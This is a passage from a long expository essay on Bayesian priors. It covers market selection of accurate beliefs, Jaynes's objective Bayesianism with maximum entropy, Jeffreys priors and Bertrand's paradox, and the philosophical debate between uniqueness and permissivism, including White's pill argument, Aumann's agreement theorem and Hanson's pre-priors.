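If people with inaccurate beliefs keep losing money to people with accurate ones, a market might correct for bad priors in the long run without anyone having to identify them. Suppose two people each have $100 to bet on a coin flip. One is 70% confident of heads and spends $70 on heads tickets and $30 on tails tickets, while the other is 50% confident and spends $50 on each. A ticket that pays $1 on heads will then sell for 60 cents, the average of their credences weighted by their money. If the coin lands heads, the first person will have $116.67 and the second $83.33. The first person's share of the money will have risen from 50% to 58.3%, and Bayes' rule would raise a 50% credence in that person's view by the same amount after one head. A market of such bettors therefore behaves like a single Bayesian whose credence in each person's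 view is that person's share of the money.

The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed markets of this kind in 1992. They found that if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, people who invest to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly recommended, do best in the long run. Accurate beliefs alone are not enough. A trader who correctly gives heads a 70% probability but stakes everything on heads each time will probably be ruined, while a more cautious trader with less accurate beliefs survives.

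Alvaro Sandroni reached a more favourable conclusion in 2000. In his model, people also decide how much to save and can trade tickets on every possible event. Among equally patient people, those who predict less accurately eventually lose almost all their wealth to those who predict more accurately, whatever their attitudes to risk.

Blume and Easley confirmed in 2006 that traders with accurate beliefs win if everyone is equally patient and can trade on everything, and showed that they may not win otherwise. Someone who gives heads a 50% chance when the true chance is 70% falls behind an accurate rival by about 8% per toss, but can still survive if the rival values the next round's spending about 8% less than they do. If people can't trade on everything, a trader with false beliefs may drive out one with true beliefs, for example because the false beliefs make that trader save more.

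Real markets move money from some traders to others. Brad Barber and colleagues examined every trade on the Taiwan stock market from 1995 to 1999. They found that trading cost individual investors about 3.8 percentage points of return a year, while institutions gained about 1.5 points. Fees and taxes made up much of the individuals' loss, and the researchers saw only trades, so they couldn't tell how much of the loss came from inaccurate beliefs. Losing traders don't necessarily disappear either, since people can replace their losses from their wages and new investors keep arriving.

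Even an ideal market affects only beliefs that people bet on. The person who believed the Moon was made of cheese would have lost no money if they had never bought or sold a ticket on that claim.

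## Objective Bayesianism: one prior for each state of information

Bets and forecasts can show that a prior was bad only after the results are in. Objective Bayesians want rules that determine which prior a person should hold before then. Jaynes argued for such rules for decades because he thought Bayesian reasoning would have no place in science without them.

### Jaynes's charge

D'Agostini quotes and answers Jaynes's complaint that priors are "basically arbitrary and undefined" if they represent only people's opinions. Jaynes argued that it seems only private introspection could produce such priors, and different people would produce different ones. He wanted two people with the same prior information to assign the same prior probabilities.

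Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, argues that people with the same information should assign the same prior probabilities. He calls this the most elementary requirement of consistency, and objects that Savage allowed reasonable people to violate it. Jaynes thinks a competent engineer's judgement of a machine's reliability, if based on calculations of stress and wear, deserves as much respect as a random experiment. But he argues that a statistical analysis should use the calculations themselves and leave out the engineer's opinion. He thinks personal probability belongs to psychology.

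Jaynes agreed with de Finetti that a prior describes somebody's knowledge and that no experiment could measure it. He therefore accepted that priors are personal and depend on the information a person has, but he thought that this information determines a single prior.

He limited the claim to what he called *testable* information, meaning that anyone can check whether a proposed prior agrees with it. "The quantity is less than 6" is testable. "Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that it might be more than 100" is not, even if Jones is wise and the remark is relevant. Nor is the farmer's reading of the evening sky. Jaynes hoped somebody would find a way to use such information, but he had none to offer, so his rules could give a prior to the meteorologist but not to the farmer.

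### Indifference

The oldest rule is the *principle of indifference*. It requires people to have equal credences in two possibilities if their evidence supports neither more than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who knows only that a die is symmetrical. Subjective Bayesians allow this person to give each face a probability of 1/6, while objective Bayesians require it.

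When a person spreads probability evenly over the possibilities, the result depends on how they list them. If they listed only "6" and "not 6" for a die roll, they would give each 50%. This is a mistake because "not 6" covers five faces shaped just like the 6. Many questions have no such symmetry. Someone who knew nothing about what the Moon is made of could give 50% to cheese and 50% to everything else, or a third each to cheese, rock and ice.

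The philosopher Rudolf Carnap looked for symmetry in language instead. He held that two sentences should have the same prior if they differ only in which names they attach to which things. "Emerald A is green and emerald B is blue" must then be as probable as "emerald A is blue and emerald B is green". The usual objection is that the result depends on the language, so people who sorted emeralds into grue and bleen would end up with different priors.

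Another objection comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. One urn holds five white balls and five black ones. A second urn holds ten white and black balls in an unknown mixture. Indifference gives a 50% probability of drawing white from either urn, although the person knows much more about the first. Some Bayesians conclude that the credence for the second urn can be a range of numbers instead of a single one. Others keep the single number, and the difference in knowledge can still affect how a draw changes the person's credence. Suppose the person considers all eleven possible mixtures in the second urn equally probable, draws a white ball from it and puts it back. Their probability of drawing white again from that urn rises to 70%, but after the same draw from the first urn it would stay at 50%.

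### Maximum entropy

Indifference gives no guidance when the evidence favours some possibilities over others. Suppose someone knows that a die has averaged 4.5 over a great many rolls, compared with 3.5 for a fair die, and knows nothing else about it. Many sets of probabilities have an average of 4.5. Jaynes's rule is to choose the one with the greatest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread:

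H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₆ ln p₆).

The entropy is zero if one face is certain, and reaches its maximum of 1.79 if all six are equally probable. When the average has to be 4.5, the solution makes each number about 1.45 times as probable as the number below it. The table compares it with two other sets that have the same average:

| Probabilities | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
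| Maximum entropy | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% | 1.61 |
| Equal from 3 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1.39 |
| Only 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |

Someone who chose the second or third set would rule out some faces without any evidence against them. Jaynes's solution fits what the person knows and assumes as little as possible about everything else.

Jaynes also justifies the rule by counting. Suppose 20 rolls average 4.5. They might consist of one 1, two 2s, two 3s, three 4s, five 5s and seven 6s, which is close to the maximum-entropy proportions. Those rolls can be ordered in about 168 billion ways. Five each of 3, 4, 5 and 6 can be ordered in about 12 billion ways, and ten 4s and ten 5s in only 184,756. As the number of rolls grows, the maximum-entropy proportions can occur in overwhelmingly more ways than any others with the same average.

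This doesn't guarantee that a real die will behave that way. Someone who knew that the maker had weighted the die to favour 5 would have a different maximum-entropy prior. If the rolls keep differing from a prediction, Jaynes concluded, some influence is missing from the calculation. His example is Josiah Willard Gibbs, who in effect maximized entropy and got the wrong heat capacities for real materials because physicists had not yet discovered that energy comes in discrete levels. Jaynes thought the rule was most useful when it failed in this way. That seems right, but it means treating the prior as an assumption to test, as Gelman and Hennig recommend, rather than as a final answer about what someone should believe.

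### Jeffreys priors and changes of unit

A quantity such as a length has infinitely many possible values and no natural list of equal cases. Jaynes proposed asking which changes would turn the problem into an equivalent one. Suppose two observers want to estimate how often a radioactive source emits particles. Their watches run at different speeds, so that one measures a rate λ and the other measures the same rate as qλ. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and must use the same prior, f. For the two priors to agree about the source,

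f(λ) = q × f(qλ)

must hold for every q. The only solutions are proportional to 1/λ. Under this prior, a rate between 1 and 10 is as probable as one between 10 and 100, and changing the units makes no difference.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had already recommended the 1/λ prior for positive quantities, and physicists often call it a *Jeffreys prior*. It resolves the disagreement about the car that takes between one and two minutes to cover a mile. The onlookers gave 50% and 67% to a time under a minute and a half, but with this prior both would give about 58%.

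Jeffreys also had a more general rule, which bases the prior on how sharply the data could distinguish neighbouring values of the unknown quantity. For a proportion, such as the share of seeds that sprout, Jeffreys's rule, Jaynes's method and plain indifference each give a different prior. All three belong to the Beta family, like the priors in the seed trial:

| Prior for a proportion | Imaginary successes and failures | Probability of success after 1 success in 1 trial | After 3 successes in 10 trials |
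|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference over all proportions | 1 and 1 | 67% | 33% |
| Jeffreys's general rule | ½ and ½ | 75% | 32% |
| Jaynes's rule | 0 and 0 | practically 100% | 30% |

Jaynes defends his answer with the case of a chemist who finds a compound in an unlabelled jar. If one small sample dissolves in water, the chemist will be nearly sure that the rest will too, so 67% is much too low. But a person who already knows that both outcomes are possible should use the prior with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The priors then differ because the information differs, as Jaynes required. Someone still has to judge which description fits the chemist, who presumably knows that some compounds dissolve and others don't, and that samples from the same jar usually behave alike.

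### Williamson's norms

Williamson's version of objective Bayesianism has three norms. Credences must obey the probability axioms, and they must match known chances or frequencies (chance-matching). Among the credences these two norms allow, people should choose the set with the greatest entropy, a norm he calls *equivocation*. Elliot notes that with finitely many possibilities, only one set of credences satisfies all three norms.

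Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of rain is between 60% and 90%. The axioms allow any credence, chance-matching narrows it to that range, and equivocation selects 60%, the value closest to 50%. If the range were 10% to 40%, the answer would be 40%.

Williamson argues that de Finetti should have ended up with these norms too. Late in life, de Finetti replaced bets with proper scoring rules. Williamson thinks that someone who wants to minimize an expected penalty will naturally also want to minimize the worst expected penalty. In the rain example, the forecaster doesn't know the chance, so they can work out their expected Brier penalty at each end of the range:

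| Announced probability | Expected penalty if the chance is 60% | Expected penalty if the chance is 90% | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Announcing 60% has the smallest worst case, and equivocation also gives 60%. If the forecaster uses the logarithmic score, which Williamson considers better supported than the Brier score, minimizing the worst case always gives the credences with the greatest entropy.

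Elliot replies that minimizing an expected penalty and minimizing the worst expected penalty serve different purposes. De Finetti used the expected penalty to show that people should report whatever credence they already have. The worst-case rule is for choosing which credence to have, and de Finetti never wanted a general rule for that. The worst-case rule also requires a set of possible chances to compare, which neither coherence nor de Finetti's theory provides. Elliot adds that there are also good arguments for the Brier score, so de Finetti had no need to switch to the logarithmic one.

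De Finetti had considered the worst-case rule and called it absurd because it would give 50% to every event, so rain, snow and dry weather would add up to 150%. Elliot thinks this dismissal was too quick, because one can require the credences to be coherent first, and the rule then gives a third to each. So Elliot's reply shows that de Finetti could consistently refuse Williamson's norms, but not that the norms are wrong. The case for them depends on whether people should guard against the worst outcome. A forecaster with grounds for thinking that a 90% chance of rain is much more plausible than a 60% chance has a reason to announce more than 60%.

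### The cube and the circle

Rules like these would remove arbitrariness only if they gave the same answer however a person described the problem. Suppose someone knows only that a cube's sides are between 0 and 1 metre long. How probable is it that the sides are shorter than half a metre?

| What the person spreads credence over evenly | Condition for a side under ½ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
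| Length of a side, from 0 to 1 | Length under ½ | 1/2 |
| Area of a face, from 0 to 1 | Area under ¼ | 1/4 |
| Volume, from 0 to 1 | Volume under ⅛ | 1/8 |

The three conditions describe the same cubes. In this case, indifference is description-dependent, and nobody can coherently hold all three credences at once.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Roger White defends the principle by arguing that it applies only when the evidence is balanced between certain possibilities. The contradiction arises from judging the evidence to be balanced over both lengths and areas, and at least one of these judgements must be false. This may save the principle, but anyone who uses it still has to find out which judgement is true, and information about how the cube was made would help. If a machine cuts wire for the edges at random lengths, that is a reason to spread credence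 evenly over lengths. If it pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould, volume is the better choice.

Jeffreys's prior does better in some versions of the puzzle. The encyclopedia describes a square with sides between 1 and 4 centimetres long. The probability that the sides are shorter than 2 centimetres is 1/2 whether the prior is proportional to 1/length or to 1/area. But the method breaks down for the cube, because its sides can be as short as we like and the prior's total near zero is infinite. We could fix this by choosing a smallest possible length. The answer would then be the same whichever variable we used, but it would depend on the smallest length. The probability of a side under half a metre is about 90% if the smallest length is a millimetre, and about 95% if it is a thousandth of a millimetre.

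The mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous puzzle of this kind in 1889. If a line is drawn at random across a circle, what is the probability that the part inside the circle, the chord, is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside? The chord is longer if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If every distance of the midpoint from the centre is equally probable, the answer is 1/2. If the two points where the line meets the circle are equally likely to be anywhere on it, the answer is 1/3, because the second point has to land on the third of the circle farthest from the first. If the midpoint is equally likely to be anywhere inside the circle, the answer is 1/4, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

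Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, identifies exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to say that Bertrand's question is several different questions, each with its own answer. The other, whose main defender is Jaynes, is to argue that it is a single question with a single answer.

Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, imagines someone tossing long straws at a circle on the floor. Bertrand didn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so if the question has an answer at all, it must be the same for a slightly smaller circle or one slightly to the left. Jaynes proves that only 1/2 meets this condition. For example, if the midpoints were spread evenly over one circle, they would not be spread evenly over another circle beside it. He and a colleague tested the result by tossing broom straws, while standing, at a circle five inches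 across, and the lengths of the 128 chords agreed closely with his prediction.

Jaynes concludes that people should be indifferent between problems rather than between events. If two problems differ only in something the question leaves open, they must have the same answer. His success with straws is impressive because he predicted the frequencies without having observed any. The prediction worked because someone who can't aim well enough to be sure of hitting the circle can't make the straws favour one circle over its neighbour.

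But another way of drawing a line at random has other symmetries. Suppose somebody spins a pointer at the centre of the circle twice and joins the two points on the circle where it stops. About one chord in three will be long enough. This fraction doesn't depend on the circle's size or position either, provided the pointer moves with the circle. Symmetry therefore gives an answer only once somebody has decided what "at random" means.

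Jaynes admitted that the method fails for some problems. In one, a mixture of wine and water is known to be at least half wine, and the task is to find the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. Spreading credence evenly over the share of wine gives 1/2, but spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine gives 1/3. Jaynes suspected that this problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy all the symmetries. He also saw no way to define in advance which problems his method could solve.

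### An experiment that records nothing

Physicists looking for rare particles often see none in an experiment. If an experiment of that size and length would produce λ events on average, the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ), which is close to 1 when λ is very small and about 5% when λ is 3.

With a uniform prior, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λ), and there is a 95% probability that λ is less than about 3. This is the calculation behind the monopole example, in which a small detector ran for a day. If the physicists run the same detector for ten days and still see nothing, the upper limit on the daily rate falls by a factor of ten.

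With the 1/λ prior, the posterior is proportional to e^(−λ)/λ, which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. D'Agostini points out in *Overcoming priors anxiety* that the result is then always 0 ± 0, regardless of how sensitive the detector was or how long it ran, so even a one-second run would seem to prove that the particles don't exist.

The physicists could avoid this by excluding extremely small values of λ. If they exclude everything below a millionth, the upper limit is about 0.43, and if they exclude everything below a trillionth, it is about 0.17. Both limits are much lower than 3, and both depend on a cut-off that has nothing to do with the experiment.

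Jaynes could reply that nobody in this situation is completely ignorant. He recognized that his priors for ignorance don't describe any realistic state of knowledge, and saw them as a first step towards a prior that does. That answers the objection, but it means the rule doesn't give the physicists the prior they need. D'Agostini thinks it should come from what they know. People who have spent years building a detector must have thought it had a reasonable chance of finding something, and any prior that reflects this will give a sensible limit. The uniform prior is good enough for this, though it isn't always right. In the monopole example, the physicist who used it had forgotten that larger detectors had already found nothing.

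D'Agostini makes a similar complaint about Jeffreys's prior for the size of measurement errors. The standard prior treats errors of a thousandth of a millimetre and errors of ten centimetres as equally reasonable. If two ruler measurements of a sheet of paper differ by 0.3 millimetres, being 99.9% sure of the result under this prior means allowing for an error of about 9.5 centimetres, which D'Agostini considers ridiculous. Anyone who has used a ruler expects errors of around a millimetre, perhaps half or double that, and can choose a prior accordingly.

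D'Agostini also worries that physicists will mistake the standard priors for the only legitimate ones. One paper in a leading physics journal rejected the uniform prior for a positive quantity because it "has no basis that we know of in Bayesian theory" and used this to argue against Bayesian methods.

### Indifference and learning

Beddor thinks indifference faces a deeper problem than the cube. Before people have any evidence about the world, nothing favours the hypothesis that it is roughly as it appears over the hypothesis that they are living in a simulation or being deceived by a demon. Nothing favours a world in which the future resembles the past over one in which it doesn't, either. Beddor argues that people who divide their credence evenly among all such possibilities will never learn from experience. After seeing many green emeralds, they will be no more confident that the next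 one is green than that it is some other colour.

The priors for two emeralds show how this happens. One prior gave 1/3 to each matching pair and 1/6 to each mixed pair, and another did the reverse. A person who thinks each prior is equally likely to be right should average them, which gives 1/4 to every pair, so seeing a green emerald doesn't change their 50% credence that the next will be green. Neth noted that the same happens in a longer series to anyone who treats every sequence as equally probable.

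Maximum entropy can also prevent learning from experience. Jaynes showed that if someone knows only the average number of successes in a series of trials, the rule makes the trials independent, so no result is evidence about any other. He considered this a strength, because he thought nobody should assume a connection without information about one. But people who know nothing about emeralds would then never learn about the next emerald from the ones they have seen.

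An objective Bayesian can be indifferent over proportions of green emeralds instead of over sequences. This gives the beginner's prior from the seed trial, under which seeing green emeralds raises the probability that the next one is green. But this description was chosen because it allows learning, and indifference can't justify that choice. Another option is chance-matching, which sets the credence close to the observed frequency. People then learn by replacing their earlier credences instead of updating them with Bayes' rule.

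Beddor finds the other proposed rules, such as regularity and chance-matching, too weak to exclude even the cheese believer. Beddor adds that even if objective Bayesians found rules that were neither too weak nor too strong, they would still have to explain why those rules are the right ones.

### When is anyone completely ignorant?

Jaynes took complete ignorance as the natural starting point, from which a person adds one piece of information after another. D'Agostini asks when anyone is in that state: "At conception or at birth?" Some knowledge may even be coded in our DNA. D'Agostini also dismisses the goal of agreement between people with the same information, calling it idealistic and of little practical relevance because no two people ever know exactly the same things.

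Jaynes replied to the first objection that rejecting complete ignorance because nobody is ever completely ignorant would be as absurd as rejecting geometry because no physical object is a point. That is fair as a defence of the idea, and the same comparison helps with D'Agostini's other objection. Two people never share all their information, but they may share everything relevant to a die. In the six-box game, for example, everyone who knows the set-up gives the same answer.

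The comparison is less helpful when people have a great deal of relevant knowledge that they can't list. Ignoring the width of a pencil line hardly affects a calculation in geometry, but ignoring what a carpenter knows about rulers changed the error in the paper's length from about a millimetre to nearly ten centimetres. Jaynes would agree that the carpenter's knowledge belongs in the calculation, but somebody has to turn it into a number, and two careful people might arrive at different numbers.

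### Sprenger's defence of subjective priors

Jaynes wanted a single prior because he thought science had to be independent of the scientist's personality. In *The Objectivity of Subjective Bayesianism*, Sprenger (2017) questions whether this independence is what makes science objective. Critics say that subjective priors prevent scientists from agreeing, let personal values into the results and replace standard procedures with individual judgement.

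Sprenger answers that the usual alternative, the significance test, has the same faults. Researchers must decide which effects are large enough to matter and whether to test for an effect in one direction or both. He also doubts that agreement and standard procedures are valuable in themselves, since researchers can apply a standard procedure without thinking. He proposes that, to be objective, scientists should state their assumptions so that others can criticize them, and check whether their conclusions hold under different assumptions.

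His example is a dispute about precognition. In 2011 the psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments that seemed to show people sensing the future. In one, participants chose which of two pictures they preferred, and a computer then picked one of the two at random. The participants' choices matched the computer's later picks more often than chance would predict. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results.

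Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues reanalysed the data using a default prior that goes back to Jeffreys. If precognition exists, this prior gives a 50% probability that its effect is larger than one standard deviation, and a 6% probability that it is larger than ten. Bem and two colleagues objected that effects in psychology are typically about a quarter of a standard deviation, and proposed a prior that gave 90% probability to effects smaller than half a standard deviation. Wagenmakers's group disputed this, citing a survey of published articles suggesting that substantial effects are as likely as small ones. With the default prior, the data from the first experiment were about 1.6 times as probable under precognition as under chance, and with Bem's prior they were about 4.9 times as probable. Over all nine experiments, the data gave little support to precognition under the default prior,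 while Bem's group claimed overwhelming support.

The default prior didn't settle the matter, since Bem's group considered such large effects unrealistic. Wagenmakers's group also recalculated the results for a range of prior widths. Most of the experiments favoured chance across most of the range, and only one consistently favoured precognition. Readers could therefore see that Bem's conclusion depended on a fairly specific prior.

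Sprenger leaves aside the comparison with objective Bayesianism, and his defence doesn't meet Jaynes's requirement. The two groups could share all their evidence about the size of effects in psychology and still choose different priors. Jaynes would say that at least one group had made a mistake. Sprenger is satisfied that both groups had to state their priors openly, which let everyone see that they disagreed about how large psychological effects usually are and whether precognition should be an exception.

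## Can people with the same evidence rationally hold different priors?

The two groups who disagreed about precognition could have pooled everything they knew and still chosen different priors. Jaynes, who wanted one prior for each state of information, would have said that at least one group was wrong. Philosophers call the general form of this position *uniqueness*, the view that a body of evidence allows only one rational credence in any proposition. *Permissivism* is the view that evidence sometimes allows several.

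Two sisters disagree about whether their brother, who gave up smoking a month ago, will be smoking a year from now. One is 70% confident that he won't be, and the other is 40% confident. Both have known him all his life and watched him start again twice, and they have talked about it until neither has anything to add. At least one of them is irrational if uniqueness is true, but both may be rational if permissivism is true.

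### How many priors to allow

Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, sorts Bayesians by how many priors they allow. Extreme permissive Bayesians allow every coherent prior, and impermissive Bayesians allow only one. Moderate permissive Bayesians allow more than one but not all, so they can forbid the cheese believer's prior and still let the sisters differ.

Many objections to permissivism affect only the extreme version. Most people think that anyone who has seen nothing but green emeralds should be more confident that all emeralds are green than that all are grue. Moderate permissivists can agree and forbid priors that favour grue. They can also require people to match their credences to known chances, which rules out many coherent priors but leaves many others. Meacham notes that defenders of uniqueness have therefore usually relied on some form of indifference principle, with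 all its difficulties.

The main objection to uniqueness is that nothing seems to determine the exact numbers it requires. Meacham describes a person who has just come into existence with no evidence, and asks what credence they should have that there are several thousand chickens nearby. Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that uniqueness implies an exact number of black ravens, such as 28, that a person must see before they can rationally believe that all ravens are black. General principles of good reasoning don't supply such numbers, so defenders of uniqueness may have to accept them as unexplained facts.

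Permissivists also have something to explain, as *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues. If the evidence about the brother allows both 40% and 70% but not 99%, something must set the limits. Unexplained limits seem easier to accept than an unexplained exact number, because limits can be vague.

A defender of uniqueness can also deny that the sisters have the same evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence, since a lifetime of other experience may affect what they should conclude. Schoenfield accepts that this explains some disagreements, but not those between palaeontologists about what killed the dinosaurs, who get their relevant evidence from the same books and papers. If shopping in Ohio counted as relevant evidence about dinosaurs, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist had more of it than a philosopher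 who had visited more grocery stores. Goldman's point is stronger for the sisters, whose evidence includes countless small impressions of their brother. But it doesn't settle what they should think if they do share all their evidence, so we can suppose that they do.

### White's pill

Roger White, who also defended the principle of indifference, published an influential argument against permissivism in 2005. He imagines pills that produce opinions. One would make a person believe that the brother will succeed, and the other would make them believe that he will fail. Adapted from Schoenfield's account, the argument runs like this:

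1. Suppose the evidence makes it rational to believe that the brother will succeed, and also rational to believe that he will fail.
2. Someone who studies the evidence carefully will then end up with a rational belief.
3. Someone who takes one of the pills at random will also end up with a belief that is rational on the evidence.
4. If both methods are certain to produce a rational belief, neither is more likely than the other to produce a true one.
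5. So a person who wants the truth has no reason to study the evidence instead of taking a pill.
6. That is absurd, so the evidence cannot make both beliefs rational.

Schoenfield rejects step 4. People have *epistemic standards*, which they use to form opinions from evidence and which they think are likely to lead to the truth. A Bayesian's prior plays this role. If the pill changes a person's opinion but not their standards, it may leave them with a belief that is mistaken by those standards. If it changes their standards too, they will be satisfied afterwards, but before taking it they have no reason to think the new standards are as likely to lead to the truth.

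The Brier score shows how each sister would see the choice. The table gives the penalty each expects, by her own credence, from 70%, from 40%, and from a pill that produces one or the other at random:

| Credence in the brother's success | Penalty the hopeful sister expects | Penalty the doubtful sister expects |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Random pill | 0.255 | 0.285 |

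Each sister expects to do best with her own credence. This is true of anyone with a coherent credence under a proper scoring rule, so no one who already has an opinion will want the pill.

Meacham similarly points out that permissive Bayesians let people start with different priors, but that each person's prior and evidence, together with Bayes' rule, determine a single answer. The sisters may differ, but neither may switch to the other's number without new evidence. This also helps answer the philosopher David Christensen, who finds it unstable to keep a belief while admitting that the evidence supports another equally well. *Impermissive Bayesianism* replies that his objection already assumes uniqueness. If support depends on the prior as well as the evidence, the evidence supports 70% for the hopeful sister and 40% for the doubtful one, and neither has to admit that her own number lacks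 support.

One reply from White's side is that the table proves too little. The cheese believer also expects to do best with their own credence, so expecting your own prior to do best is no reason to trust it. Schoenfield concedes that the hopeful sister cannot defend her standards without using them, but adds that defenders of uniqueness couldn't show that theirs were the only rational ones without using them either. That is true, but a defender of uniqueness can say that people who disagree have made a mistake, while the hopeful sister has to say that her sister has reasoned faultlessly and is still less likely to be right. This is consistent, because a rational opinion can be inaccurate, but it gives her little to say to a third person who asks which of them to believe.

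Schultheis (2018), in *Belief and Evidence*, argues that permissivists have particular trouble with credences at the edge of the allowed range. Suppose the range is 40% to 70%. People can seldom be sure where such a range ends, so the hopeful sister, at 70%, should worry that the limit is really 65% and that she is irrational. A credence of 55% would be safer, but if she ought to move there, 70% was not rational after all. She could reply that she wants to be right about her brother, not safely within a range, and that moving to 55% would raise her expected penalty, calculated from her own credence, from 0.21 to about 0.23. She would still hold an opinion that she suspects is irrational.

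The pill is also harder to refuse for a person who has no prior yet, because they have no standards by which to rank the two opinions. *Impermissive Bayesianism* suggests in a note that a permissivist could allow several starting credences, but only ones that come from the right kind of process, which presumably excludes random pills.

### If you had grown up elsewhere

Many people have in effect taken one of White's pills without choosing to. Schoenfield describes someone who grew up in a religious community, has thought hard about the arguments for God's existence and finds them convincing. This person learns that they would have rejected the same arguments if they had grown up elsewhere. Should they now be less confident that God exists?

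Schoenfield compares the religious case with one involving a drug. You solve a logic problem, then learn that your teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put something in your coffee that makes people reason badly. You should clearly become less confident in your answer. But the reason could be either that your belief may be irrational or that it may be false, and what to conclude about the religious case depends on which explanation is right.

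A religious believer who would have been an atheist with a different upbringing may still be rational. If both upbringings would have given them reasonable standards, one supporting belief and the other supporting atheism, their opinion would have been rational either way. But this doesn't address the worry that their belief is false, because someone who sets aside their own reasoning has no grounds for expecting their upbringing to have led them to the truth.

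Schoenfield argues that worrying about falsehood in this way goes too far. A perfectly rational hermit might consider the arguments with no community to influence them, knowing that the evidence allows either conclusion. If the hermit sets aside their own reasoning, they too have no grounds for expecting to reach the true conclusion. The principle would therefore require everyone to give up their opinion whenever the evidence allows two, whatever its origin, so a permissivist has to reject it. Schoenfield advises against taking the pill, but thinks that someone who has already taken one shouldn't worry about it.

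White has a case that makes it sound odd that people with the same evidence could rationally hold different views. A student has no view about a philosophical question, but knows that studying at Oxford would rationally lead them to one answer and studying at Harvard to the other, on the same arguments. Oxford then offers them a place. People should normally defer to a future self who will know more, so the student should seemingly adopt Oxford's answer as soon as they read the offer, which would be ridiculous. Schoenfield replies that we should defer to our future selves only if they will have the same standards as we do now. Similarly, an atheist doesn't defer to a priest about miracles, although the priest knows more about the Bible.

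This defence works only if both upbringings produce rational standards. A person worried about their upbringing may doubt that theirs did, and they can't settle the doubt by relying on their confidence in those standards. Schoenfield is also more cautious about beliefs that people acquire late, such as at university, because these are more likely to conflict with their older beliefs and standards.

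### Aumann's agreement theorem

Economists have a separate reason to care whether priors can differ. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people have the same prior and their posteriors for an event are *common knowledge*, those posteriors must be equal, so the two cannot "agree to disagree". Common knowledge means that both people know both posteriors, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

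Suppose somebody rolls a fair die under a cup. One player learns whether the number is low (1 to 3) or high (4 to 6), and the other learns whether it is odd or even. Each knows what kind of information the other has. They want to know whether the number is a 2 or a 6, and it is in fact a 2.

The low-or-high player knows that the number is low and says 1/3. The other player learns nothing from this, because the answer would also have been 1/3 for a high number. The odd-or-even player knows that the number is even and says 2/3. That player would have said 0 for an odd number, so the low-or-high player now knows that the number is 2, the only low even number, and says 100%. The answer would have been 50% for a high even number, so the odd-or-even player can tell that the number is low and also says 100%. They have reached agreement by exchanging only probabilities.

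The proof also works without dice. The players' common knowledge leaves some set of possibilities open. Whatever one player has privately learned within that set, their credence in the event must be the same number, a, or their credence wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaged over the whole set, the probability of the event is therefore a. The same reasoning gives b for the other player. Since the players share a prior, a and b are both the probability of the same event given the same set, so they are equal.

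The sisters have exchanged all their information and still say 70% and 40%. If they are coherent, update by Bayes' rule, and have common knowledge of each other's credences, they must have different priors, which is consistent with the theorem. But the economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always received exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Stewart and Sterkenburg report that another economist, Stephen Morris, called common priors "an article of faith among economists" but found none of the arguments for them compelling. Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have personal preferences but not personal probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person.

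### Hanson on where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson argues for common priors by considering where priors come from. One result in his paper *Why Common Priors* (2001) is that two Bayesians must have the same prior if they believe that the process that gave them their priors was just as likely to have given each of them the other's.

Suppose the sisters' disagreement comes from temperament. One of them was bound to inherit a hopeful temperament and the other a doubtful one, and chance decided who got which:

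| Who got the hopeful temperament | Older sister's prior | Younger sister's prior |
|---|---|---|
| The older sister (what happened) | 70% | 40% |
| The younger sister | 40% | 70% |

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, introduces *pre-priors*, which describe what people believe about how they came to have their priors. He requires a person's prior to be what they would get by updating their pre-prior on who received which prior. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's argument, describes this requirement as treating the details of one's own creation like an update.

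For the older sister to meet this condition, her pre-prior must give the brother a 70% chance of success if she received the hopeful temperament and 40% if her sister did. The two cases were equally likely, so she must start at 55% and treat her own hopefulness as evidence that he will succeed. The younger sister must also start at 55%, but treat her older sister's hopefulness as evidence that he will fail. They therefore disagree about what their genes reveal about their brother's smoking, which is the kind of dispute about origins that Hanson has in mind.

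Presumably neither sister believes that her genes reveal anything of the kind. If the sisters got their temperaments by chance, independently of the brother's prospects, the older sister's prior should be the same in both rows of the table. Her prior in the lower row is the same as her sister's in the upper row, so the two sisters' priors must be equal. The argument doesn't determine what the common prior should be. The condition would hold if both sisters were at 55% whatever their temperaments, or if both were at 20%.

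The older sister can avoid the problem by rejecting the condition. She can say that 70% is right in both rows, and that if she had inherited the doubtful temperament, she would have been rational but further from the truth. This is Schoenfield's permissivism applied to genes. Hanson replies that if people have no reason to think their priors came from a process better at tracking the truth, they appear to have no reason to think their beliefs are more accurate than other people's. The reply is convincing for the sisters, who both know that chance decided which temperament each of them got. It is weaker when people have reason to think their priors came from different kinds of sources, as the meteorologist and the person with the hat do.

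### Priors that track the world

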